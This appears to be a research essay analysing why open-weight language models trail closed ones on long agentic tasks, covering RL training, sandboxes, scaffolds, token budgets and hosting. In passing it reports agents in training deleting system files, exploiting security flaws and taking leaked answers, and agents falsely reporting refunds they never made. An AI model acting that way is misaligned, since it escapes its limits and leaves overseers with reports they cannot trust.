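Here o is one rollout, |o| is its length in tokens, oₜ is its t-th token, and Σₜ sums over the tokens. θ is the model's current weights. π_θ(oₜ) is the probability that the current model writes that token, given the task and everything before it, and π_old(oₜ) is the same probability under the version that produced the rollout. The ratio rₜ therefore measures how much more likely the token has become. D measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference model, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

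The clip function keeps rₜ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a successful rollout had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% in this step does not increase the objective any further. This prevents a few lucky rollouts from changing the model too much.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns from differences in grades within a group. If all 16 rollouts fail or all 16 succeed, every grade equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about the job. A group of 16 contains at least one success only 28% of the time when the success rate is 2% (1 − 0.98¹⁶), compared with 99.7% of the time when it is 30%.

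Long tasks also make each group use more tokens. Sixteen answers of 2,000 tokens come to 32,000 tokens, while 16 rollouts of 500,000 tokens come to 8 million. If the model gets 30% of the questions right but completes only 2% of the long tasks, the developer generates on average about 32,000 tokens for each group of answers that contains a success and 29 million for each group of rollouts that does, or 900 times as many. Larger groups don't avoid this, because at a 2% success rate, a 95% chance of at least one success requires 149 rollouts, or about 75 million tokens.

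A small lead in reliability can therefore make a large difference to how much a developer learns from long jobs. The table below shows the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains both successes and failures. It uses the same two invented models as before, which get 99% and 98% of steps right and fail a job after any mistake.

| Steps in the job | Closed model (99% per step) | Open-weight model (98% per step) |
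|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 96% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 300 | 55% | 4% |

On ten-step tasks, the weaker model gets more useful groups because the stronger one often succeeds in all 16 attempts. On 300-step tasks, the stronger model gets about 15 times as many as the weaker one. With the same method and the same number of chips, the weaker model could catch up on short tasks but fall further behind on long ones.

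This calculation probably overstates the leader's advantage, because developers don't pick training tasks at random. DeepSeek kept a synthetic agent task for V3.2 only if the model completed it at least once in 100 attempts. A task with a 2% success rate has an 87% chance of passing that filter, compared with 18% for a task with a 0.2% success rate. For mathematics and science, Z.ai chose problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. A follower can thus train on tasks just above its current level and move on to longer jobs as it improves, though it still reaches the 300-step jobs later than the leader.

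### Which step earned the grade

In GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent spends steps 12 to 30 on a wrong theory about empty cells, then recovers and finishes the port, the update makes the wasted steps more likely too. This should average out, because irrelevant steps turn up in failures about as often as in successes, but it takes a large number of rollouts.

Suppose the agent can read or skip the old program's tests at step 40, and reading them raises its chance of success from 20% to 40%. The developer needs about 40 rollouts with each choice before the difference in success rates reaches two standard errors. If the success rates were 10% and 90%, two rollouts with each choice would be enough. A single step of a long job rarely matters that much, whereas one wrong step in a short physics calculation usually ruins the answer.

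An older method, PPO, trains a second model, a critic, to estimate at each point how well the rollout is going. A step that raises the estimate gets credit, even if the job later fails. Another method, GiGPO, works out finer credit from the final grades. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested PPO, GiGPO and GRPO. With all three, the trained agents still beat the untrained versions when both had many attempts at each task. These results suggest that reinforcement learning also lets agents do things they could hardly do before. If it had only made existing skills more reliable, the untrained models would have caught up. The models had only four to eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about a model the size of Kimi K3.

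The factor 1/|o| in the formula causes another problem by giving every rollout the same total weight. Each step of a 50-step failure then counts a fifth as much as each step of a ten-step success, so the model learns little from any one mistake in a long failure. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), a paper on training agents to use websites, replaces the factor with a constant so that steps count equally in rollouts of any length. But a few very long failures can then dominate an update.

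A stronger teacher model can judge every token of a student's attempts. Each token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for it to the student's. If the teacher gives a command a 60% chance and the student gives it 20%, the advantage is ln 3, or 1.1. If the teacher gives it only 5%, the advantage is −1.4. Because this method doesn't compare attempts, Z.ai could use a single rollout per task in the last stage of training GLM-5. DeepSeek used more than 40 teachers for V4.1 Flash. But a teacher must already be able to do the task, and developers usually train teachers with reinforcement learning on final grades, so the problem of learning from those grades remains.

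### A machine for every attempt

Each rollout needs its own sandbox, because agents change files, install software and sometimes break things. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform DeepSeek built for this. One training or testing job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes. A single unit of the platform has about 160 servers, creates about 3 million sandboxes a day and has run about 380,000 at once. At that daily rate, one unit would take 17 days to create as many sandboxes as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K3.

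Many sandboxes can share a server because each is idle most of the time, while the model works out its next command. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a sandbox can spend about 98% of its life waiting for the model. An idle sandbox needs almost no processor time, but its files and running programs stay in memory unless the developer pauses it, as Moonshot AI does. DeepSeek changed how its servers divide up their memory and processors, so that each server could run more than 2,500 sandboxes before performance suffered, up from about 1,000.

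Starting the sandboxes is also a bottleneck, since each task may need its own software. DeepSeek's platform loads a file only when the agent uses it. When Huang and colleagues had it load every file at the start, the work took 1.7 times as long.

Sandboxes also fail, which distorts the grades. Agents in DeepSeek's training deleted system files and exploited recently published security flaws, and some obtained leaked answers from a service that distributes software packages. DeepSeek counts a crash that the agent caused as a failed rollout. *GLM-5* describes removing rollouts when the agent didn't cause the failure, because a zero would punish good work. Z.ai then fills the gaps with copies of the group's other rollouts, or drops the whole group if half or more are missing. Longer rollouts are more likely to be lost. If a machine has a 1% chance of failing in any hour, failures ruin 1% of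 one-hour rollouts and nearly 10% of ten-hour ones.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

The simplest training loop updates the model only after every rollout in a group has finished. If 15 rollouts take half an hour each, the 16th takes three hours, and each uses an equal share of the chips, the chips are busy only 22% of the time. Training on questions has this problem too, but completion times vary far more on agent tasks, where one agent stops early and another spends hours on a fault.

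Z.ai's system for GLM-5 uses separate chips for generating rollouts and for updating the weights. The first set keeps producing rollouts, more than 1,000 at a time, and the second updates the model whenever enough of them have finished. Every few updates, the system copies the new weights to the first set. DeepSeek uses the same chips for both jobs in turn and interrupts unfinished rollouts for each update. It starts a new group as soon as enough rollouts have finished, whichever groups they belong to. An earlier version of its system waited for a whole group to finish, so the slowest rollout in the group kept delaying it. Moonshot AI stops generating when a set share of rollouts has finished and resumes the rest in the next round.

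*COPC* (2026) measured the benefit of not waiting. Its training method ran 1.7 times as fast as PPO with a loop that waits.

One side effect is a bias against long tasks, because short rollouts finish first and the early updates come mostly from them. DeepSeek discards some of these early short rollouts and limits how many can run at once from each set of tasks.

A long rollout may also be out of date by the time it finishes, and it can start under one version of the model and end under another. The ratio rₜ corrects for some of this. If the old version gave a token a probability of 10% and the current one gives it 5%, the token counts half as much. An exact correction for a whole rollout would multiply the ratios of all its tokens. But if each ratio were 1.01, the product over 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000. Developers therefore correct each token separately and accept some error.

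Z.ai also ignores tokens whose ratio is too far from 1, and it discards a rollout if its oldest part comes from a version that is too many updates old. Suppose the limit is eight updates and the developer updates the model every 20 minutes. Any rollout of more than three hours is then discarded, so the model never learns from its longest tasks. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less strict rule that ignores only the outdated tokens and keeps the rest of the rollout, and DeepSeek did the same for V4.1 Flash. For V3.2, DeepSeek had excluded rollouts that drifted too far only if they scored below their group's average, because it thought old mistakes could mislead the current model.

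These corrections change how much a token counts but not the grade it receives. If an old version of the model chose well at step 40 but ruined the task at step 90 with a mistake the current version would avoid, step 40 still gets part of the blame. *COPC* also adjusts the estimate of each step's value, and its gains persisted when the rollouts were 64 updates old.

### Remembering a million tokens

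A model uses a stored record of earlier tokens to generate the next one, and this record grows with the length of the rollout. In most models, every layer stores data on every token. Kimi K3 does so in only 24 of its 93 layers, and the other 69 keep a summary of fixed size. Figures from codepointer imply that a rollout of a million tokens takes about 28 gigabytes of memory, compared with 107 if all 93 layers stored every token. The reduction helped Moonshot AI run reinforcement learning on rollouts of that length with a few hundred chips.

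DeepSeek instead reduced the computing needed. For each new token, V3.2 uses at most 2,048 earlier tokens, where a standard model would use all of them, up to the limit of 128,000. The search that selects these tokens still scans the whole history, but it takes less computing than using every token in full. Z.ai adopted the technique for GLM-5 and estimates that it cuts this part of the computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long inputs.

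A longer context window seems to help most on the longest tasks. When DeepSeek raised the context limit to a million tokens in training V4.1 Flash, the model's score kept improving on Terminal-Bench 3.0, one of the hardest public tests of agents.

### What closed developers still have

Open-weight developers have published much of this infrastructure. Moonshot AI released tools for running agents at scale along with Kimi K3's weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Prime Intellect offers a training library, Prime-RL, and a collection of environments, which Cloutier and colleagues used for most of their tests. Useful methods also spread quickly between developers. For example, Z.ai uses DeepSeek's memory technique. However, Moonshot AI did not release the reinforcement learning code that controls its sandbox software or the code for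 training its new type of layer.

DeepSeek used a standard training method for V4.1 Flash and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to larger, more varied and more checkable tasks and environments. This is a reason to doubt that algorithms are the main difference between open and closed developers, though closed developers may have better algorithms that nobody outside has seen.

A leading developer's biggest advantage may be the model it already has. A stronger model produces more useful groups on long jobs and is also better at preparing its own training. DeepSeek has its models write new tasks, build the environments and check them for faults, though it says they are still far from perfect at this. A developer with a better model should get better tasks from the same process.

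Closed developers can also work with a new model for months before customers see it. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Claude Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, which would have given Anthropic nearly four months with it before Claude Fable 5 came out. During that time, a company can use the unreleased model as a teacher or a grader, while followers can use only what is public.

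Followers have still caught up despite this advantage. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into periods of early growth, reasoning and agents, and find that the time open-weight models needed to match the first leading closed model roughly halved with each period. In their account, a leader gets ahead with a new kind of training, and the others then work out how it did so. The lag on agentic tasks would therefore be long at first and shrink as the others learn the method.

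### DeepSeek's own diagnosis

In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that closed models were improving faster than open ones and that the gap on complex tasks seemed to be widening. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives three causes: standard attention (the mechanism by which a model consults earlier tokens) required too much computation on long inputs, open-weight developers spent too little computing power on post-training, and open models were worse at following instructions and at applying their skills to unfamiliar agent tasks.

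The company responded by spending more than 10% as much on V3.2's post-training as on its pretraining. It assembled about 85,000 agentic tasks, including some 50,000 that involved searching the web and 25,000 that involved repairing software. Another 4,417 were set in 1,827 synthetic environments, where the agent might have to plan a three-day trip that met a budget and a long list of other conditions. These synthetic tasks were hard enough to be useful, as an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time on a sample of 50, and the best closed model succeeded 62% of the time.

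DeepSeek-V3.2 came out less than a month after Kimi K2 Thinking. In DeepSeek's tests, the two models scored about the same on questions but very differently on tasks that required tools.

| Test | Kind | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Static | 84.5 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Static | 94.5 | 93.1 | 94.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | Static | 23.9 | 25.1 | 26.3 |
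| MCP-Universe | Agentic | 35.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| MCP-Mark | Agentic | 20.4 | 38.0 | 50.9 |
| Tool-Decathlon | Agentic | 17.6 | 35.2 | 29.0 |

DeepSeek says it did not use the tools or environments from the three agentic tests in V3.2's reinforcement learning, so practice on those tests does not explain the model's lead over Kimi. The comparison supports the diagnosis, since open-weight models of the same generation could perform very differently on agent tasks while scoring about the same on knowledge tests. It does not show which of DeepSeek's changes mattered. DeepSeek also ran the tests itself, and Moonshot AI might have got better results from Kimi.

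The claim that open-weight developers spend too little on post-training is less certain, because it compares them with closed developers and DeepSeek gives no budget for any of those. Ten per cent of the pretraining cost may or may not be far below what OpenAI or Anthropic spent on post-training in 2025.

### What later models show

Successive models from one developer give better evidence, particularly if they share a pretrained base. GLM-5.3, for example, made its large gains on agentic tests through post-training alone. On GPQA Diamond, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek lists 88.1% for GLM-5.3. The evaluators differ and the test is nearly solved, but there is no sign that the extra training improved the model's answers to science questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which also kept its predecessor's base, scored three times as high as its predecessor on Surge AI's finance tasks. That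 result is more convincing than Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 because Surge AI is an outside evaluator.

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has a new base model about a third the size of V4 Pro's, so the differences between the two have several causes. The comparison still shows how far knowledge and agentic skill can diverge. The figures in the table are DeepSeek's own.

| Test | Kind | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
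|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, before post-training | Static | 55.2 | 42.3 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | Static | 42.7 | 39.1 | – |
| DeepSWE | Agentic | 62.7 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| AutomationBench | Agentic | 43.2 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Agentic | 11.8 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agentic | 12.4 | 31.2 | 51.8 |

V4.1 Flash knows less than V4 Pro but is a much better agent. It also doesn't clearly trail the closed model, Opus 5, by more on agent tasks than on knowledge tests. On the full Humanity's Last Exam, including the questions with pictures, V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 and Opus 5 scored 56.3, so Opus 5's odds of a correct answer were 2.2 times as high. On Surge AI's finance tasks, they scored 12.5 and 23.8, which is also an odds ratio of 2.2. These ratios don't translate directly into how many months V4.1 Flash is behind.

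Other open-weight developers report the same weakness. *K2-Horizon* reports that the main remaining gap for the largest K2-Horizon model is expert scientific reasoning, although the model beats two versions of GPT-5.6 on a simulated banking job. According to codepointer, Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K3 finds that the model trails those of the leading American developers by wide margins on Humanity's Last Exam and on CritPt, a test of research-level reasoning. The agentic results come mostly from public tests, for which developers may have prepared. Still, they suggest that DeepSeek's 2025 diagnosis no longer fits the best open-weight models, whose developers have since put much of their effort into agents.

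Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for some agentic work. *OpenSeeker-v2* (2026) presents a web-search agent trained only to imitate recorded examples, which were chosen to be difficult and informative. The agent beat others of about the same size and design. Each search could take up to 200 tool calls, so these were not short tasks. But the comparison covers only models with around 30 billion parameters, and mistakes matter less in searching than in porting a program, because a useless search does no damage.

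### Computing power and access to chips

A shortage of computing power could cause several of these problems, because it limits how many rollouts a developer can run and how large a model it can train. It should affect long tasks more than questions. A developer with half the chips can still run plenty of 32,000-token groups of answers, but only half as many groups of long jobs, at millions of tokens each.

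More computing power seems to produce better agents. When DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash, the model's scores on coding tasks kept rising with several scaffolds as reinforcement learning continued. Kimi K3.1 Pro's higher finance score also followed a substantial increase in the computing power that Moonshot AI used for post-training. Neither company says how much computing power closed developers use, so it is an inference that open-weight models trail because they have less.

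Google has plenty of chips, yet its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored near zero on the same finance tasks, which is a reason to be careful with that inference. Computing power may be necessary for a good agent, but a developer also has to use it for the right training.

Access to chips is about to constrain Chinese developers more tightly. They had been able to rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot AI expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation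 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The rule came too late to explain any lag measured so far, since Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks earlier. Slower releases would lengthen the lag on every kind of test. If the time between releases grew from six months to a year, and no other open-weight developer released a comparable model in between, the average lag would rise by three months even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. The difference in lag between agentic and static tests would grow only if developers cut back on long rollouts more than on other training.

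A Chinese developer could keep its best chips for updating the weights and generate rollouts on Chinese ones, though it would still need a great many Chinese chips. The two jobs can run on different hardware once the developer has separated them, and generating rollouts is similar to serving ordinary users. *GLM-5* reports adapting the GLM-5 model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's. The sandboxes run mostly on ordinary processors.

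American open-weight developers such as Amazon, which makes Ergo and is not subject to the limits on chips, offer a way to test how much chips matter. If a chip shortage is the main reason open-weight models trail on long tasks, Ergo's lag should be no longer on Surge AI's office tasks than on science questions. If its lag is longer on the office tasks, the cause is more likely to be something Amazon shares with Moonshot AI, such as a late start or fewer good training environments.

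## Scaffolds, token budgets and hosting

A well-trained agent can still fail a test if the scaffold discards information it needs, if its token budget runs out, or if the company hosting the model cuts off its replies. These problems make the lag of open-weight models look longer only if they hurt open-weight models more than closed ones. That can happen at many more points in an agentic task than in a static test.

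### From prompt to score

The scaffold first sends the model a prompt with the task, some general instructions and a description of each tool. After each tool call, it adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back. Once the history gets too long, the scaffold often replaces the oldest steps with a summary. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or when it runs out of tokens, steps or time.

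*Open models as a gpt-5.4-mini replacement* (Salikhov, 2026) shows how each part can fail. Salikhov built an agent around GPT-5.4 mini and a smaller helper model, then ran ten families of open-weight models in the unchanged agent on 100 tasks in a simulated online shop. Some models answered "nein" where the task required a fixed code for "no", so the grader marked correct answers wrong. Gemma 4 lost 24 tasks because its host garbled its tool calls. A request to a Qwen model failed because its history had grown to 289,000 tokens and its host accepted only 262,000. GLM-5.1 sometimes did the right work but kept going until it ran out of steps, and other models reported refunds they had never made.

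GPT-5.4 mini and its helper averaged 90.7%, the best open-weight model 86.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 61.5%. Yet CAISI had found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini when it ran both in the same simple scaffold. Some of the 29-point gap between the two may come from the kind of task or from the hosts. But Salikhov's agent also contained code that caught GPT-5.4 mini's typical mistakes, and other models make different mistakes.

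A question like the one about muons needs only a prompt, one reply and a short program that reads the answer. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports average scores of 74% to 80% for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond across several prompts and levels of randomness. That range is within chance variation on 198 questions. But prompts can matter on static tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai specifying the reply format.

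### Same model, different scaffold

Two controlled experiments kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal scaffold never shortened the history or retried failed tool calls. Their fullest scaffold did both, checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier saved state. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tested three open-weight models on 642 longer repairs in three publicly available scaffolds. One of the models was Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines.

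| Test | Model | Weights | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5.1 | Open | 52.5 | 65.5 | 0.54 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2.6 | Open | 52.0 | 60.5 | 0.35 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 | Closed | 55.0 | 63.5 | 0.35 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3 | Open | 95.6 | 96.6 | 0.27 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | Open | 96.0 | 97.7 | 0.57 |
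| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | Open | 84.1 | 91.6 | 0.72 |

The scaffold moved GLM-5.1's score by 13 points in one experiment and GLM-5.3's by only one point in the other. Most of that difference arises because GLM-5.3 scores near the maximum, which leaves little room for change. In log-odds, the changes are of similar size in both experiments, although those for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

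In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 came first in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the middle one and GLM-5.1 in the fullest. The models were at most five points apart in any scaffold, so chance probably contributed to the changes in ranking. Still, GPT-5.4, the closed model, had no consistent advantage, and the scaffold mattered more than the choice of model.

Scaffolds also change how many tokens a model uses. In tests by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, which has a single tool for typing commands and stops any command after 30 seconds.

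Older and less controlled data show larger scaffold effects. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that on the public SWE-bench leaderboard, a typical model's scores span 15.6 points across scaffolds, while the scores of different models in one scaffold span 12. But repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold typically differ by 5.4 points. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15, and thinks weaker models are generally more sensitive to the scaffold.

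The scaffold's effect on rankings also depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. On a test like OnlineMind2Web, an open-weight model's rank may depend mostly on which scaffold the evaluator picked.

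A better set-up can widen the gap between open-weight and frontier models. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares models on the same 729 office tasks, using a command line, a web browser and a fixed list of tools. A frontier model scored 77.5% with the command line and 37.1% with the list. Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open-weight model, scored 54.5% and 31.9%. The gap was 23 points with the command line, where both models did best, and five points with the list, where both did worst. It also shrank in log-odds, from 1.06 to 0.23. With a list of tools, the weaker model doesn't have to work out how the software operates, but the stronger model loses much of its freedom to write its own solution.

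### Scaffolds that a model was trained in

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in the training scaffold. If that scaffold has an editing tool that replaces a quoted passage with a new one, the model learns to quote the passage exactly. Another scaffold might require line numbers instead, and the model would then have to override a strong habit to follow the new instructions. The model may also have learned to rely on getting a summary of its earlier work at a certain point, or a warning before its token budget runs out.

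*Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026), by the investment firm Gradient, gives two scores for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Moonshot AI reported 88.3 in its own Kimi Code, the scaffold it had used in post-training. Vals AI measured 80.9 in the one scaffold it uses for every model. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.6 in the Vals AI scaffold, or 81.3 if tasks that used a fallback model count as failures. Kimi K3 was therefore ahead of Opus 5 only on Moonshot's score.

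Closed models also do better in their developers' own scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues cite a rise from 45.9% to 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro when Claude Opus 4.5 moved from a standard scaffold to Anthropic's Claude Code. An unsuitable scaffold can lower a closed model's score even more. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold made for software repair and 34% in a general-purpose one.

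A neutral scaffold is thus unfamiliar to both sides, and no clear evidence shows that it favours closed models. In Dan and colleagues' results, Kimi K3 scored 97.5% in a neutral scaffold, while GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% in OpenAI's own Codex. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 scored 88% and GPT-6 Astra 90%. The fixes for these tasks were public before developers trained the models, so exposure may have helped both. Even so, Kimi K3 could hardly have scored this well in a neutral scaffold if it depended heavily on its own.

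### Token budgets

CAISI's limit of one million weighted tokens can't be compared directly with the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed on The Last Ones, because the two institutes count differently. AISI counts the whole history every time the model rereads it, while CAISI counts reread tokens at only 2%. Suppose an agent has a history of 50,000 tokens and, at each step, reads 1,000 new tokens and writes 1,000. By CAISI's rule, each step counts as 1,000 (history) + 230 (new input) + 1,000 (output) = 2,230 weighted tokens, so the budget lasts about 450 steps. By AISI's rule, those 450 steps use about 23 million tokens, so in this example AISI's limit is about four times CAISI's.

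In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much larger token budgets raise the scores of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, and raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench. The gains were much larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a static test, where scores rose by 12 points when the models could use five million tokens instead of 64,000 and submit new answers, and by eight points when they weren't told whether an answer was right. A tight budget can therefore lower scores on both agent tasks and static tests.

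Token budgets matter most clearly on very long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Tight token budgets understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. At 80% reliability, one recent closed model could do hacking tasks about 40 minutes long with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours long with 50 million. If open-weight models gain less from extra tokens, a larger budget widens the gap in task length between them and closed models.

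The lag in months need not change, though. AISI estimated that the length of task the best models can do doubles every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million, it estimated that the trend is about 60% steeper, so the length doubles about every 2.9 months. Suppose open-weight models are 4.7 months behind. Closed models can then do tasks twice as long with the small budget and 2^(4.7/2.9), or about three times, as long with the large one. The lag is 4.7 months with either budget, provided that an open-weight model gains as much from extra tokens as earlier closed models of the same level did. The July results support that assumption for short tasks, where GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models when the limit was 20 times as high.

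### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

Comparing models with equal token budgets shows which one does more with the same amount of reading and writing. This is a suitable way to measure ability if the budget is large enough for every model to finish. A customer who pays by the task would prefer a comparison at equal cost.

On The Last Ones, 100 million tokens cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same money would buy about 185 million tokens with GLM-5.2 and seven billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each doubling of tokens adds a roughly constant amount of progress through the simulated networks. For equal money, GLM-5.2 would therefore get a little less than one doubling more than Opus, and V4 Pro about six.

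Those six doublings may not help V4 Pro much. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on this network before 100 million tokens, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, so it may hit a similar limit.

Open-weight models did save money on short hacking tasks that both models in each comparison always solved. AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and $0.28 for V4 Pro, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

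Much of V4 Pro's advantage comes from DeepSeek's discount on text the model has already read. At the prices CAISI listed in May, 100 million new tokens would have cost $174, and the same number reread from storage $1.45. Agents mostly reread their own history, so a host without this discount can be expensive. Salikhov's 100 shop tasks cost about $10.80 with GLM-5.1 at list prices without such a discount, compared with $1.18 with GPT-5.4 mini and its helper. Open-weight models are also getting more expensive. Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens for Kimi K3, up from $0.95 for Kimi K2.6, according to Kili Technology's *Kimi K3's Benchmarks and Hallucinations*.

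Giving every model equal time would favour the closed models in Salikhov's test. Kimi K2.7 took 1.8 times as long as the GPT-5.4 pair, and GLM-5.1 and V4 Pro took almost four times as long. These times depend on the host's hardware as well as the model, and anyone with enough chips can run many attempts in parallel.

### Trying more than once

Cheap attempts suggest a simple way to catch up. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

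1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to the closed model's success rate q gives the number of attempts needed to match it, n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p).

An open-weight model that succeeds at least 29% of the time needs only two attempts to match a closed model that succeeds 50% of the time. The gap on The Last Ones was larger. UK AISI and CAISI recorded one success in ten for Kimi K3 and seven in ten for the best closed model. If those rates are accurate, Kimi K3 has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts and would need 12 attempts to reach 70%. But one success in ten is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and two attempts would be enough only at the top of that range.

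The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard for the model, but a model has the same blind spots each time it starts a task, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. The table shows the effect for a model that scores 32% with one attempt, as V4 Pro did on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The last column uses an invented split in which the model always solves 20% of the tasks, solves another 24% half of the time, and never solves the rest.

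| Attempts per task | Same chance on every task | Tasks of mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 54% | 38% |
| 4 | 79% | 42.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 scored 71% on that test with one attempt. V4 Pro would match that score with four attempts per task if every task were equally hard for it, but with the mixed difficulties no number of attempts would be enough. Each further increase in p adds less to the chance of at least one success in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so for a given average score, any variation between tasks reduces the benefit of trying again. McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting a budget over several separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, which include nearly all agentic tasks.

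Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy for a cyberattack, because the attacker gets into the machine, but harder for a tax return, because one with a missed deduction looks much like a correct one. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones, and the user repeats the task until the checker accepts a result. If 30% of attempts are good, the accepted result is good with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%, however many attempts the user pays for. If the checker accepts half of the bad attempts, the probability falls to 44%. The model's own report is a poor check if the model sometimes reports refunds that it never made.

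Two tries therefore close the gap only when the gap is moderate, the weaker model can sometimes do the task, and there is a reliable way to check the result. A fair comparison would also let the closed model try twice.

### Faults in hosting

A closed model usually runs on its developer's servers or those of a few large partners. Dozens of companies may host an open-weight model, each with its own software and settings. METR and other evaluators that keep their tasks secret also need a host that doesn't store those tasks, which may rule out the developer's own service.

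When Epoch AI ran open-weight models through different hosts, some hosts returned empty or truncated replies, and others set lower token limits than they advertised. One ignored the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so all three levels gave the same score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6's scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from about 80% to below 40% across 15 hosts. Epoch counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, which makes the loss in score larger than it would be in an ordinary evaluation. These faults were more common with newer models, and evaluators usually want to test a model as soon as it comes out. Results from the first few weeks may therefore make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

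These examples show that hosting faults affect static tests too, but rare faults are worse for agents. If a host spoils 1% of replies at random, a static test loses at most about one point. A 100-step job has a 63% chance of at least one spoiled reply, and the agent may act on it unless the scaffold detects the fault and retries. Scores also depend on how the scaffold connects to the host. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service conversations.

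Some hosts also compress the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) describes a version of Qwen3.8-27B with three bits per weight instead of 16. It scored 96.9% on a mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original, but solved only 63% as many tasks on DeepSWE. An average DeepSWE task takes about 150 tool calls. If every call had to succeed, a 0.3% loss in reliability per call would explain the whole drop, and no ordinary static test could detect a loss that small.

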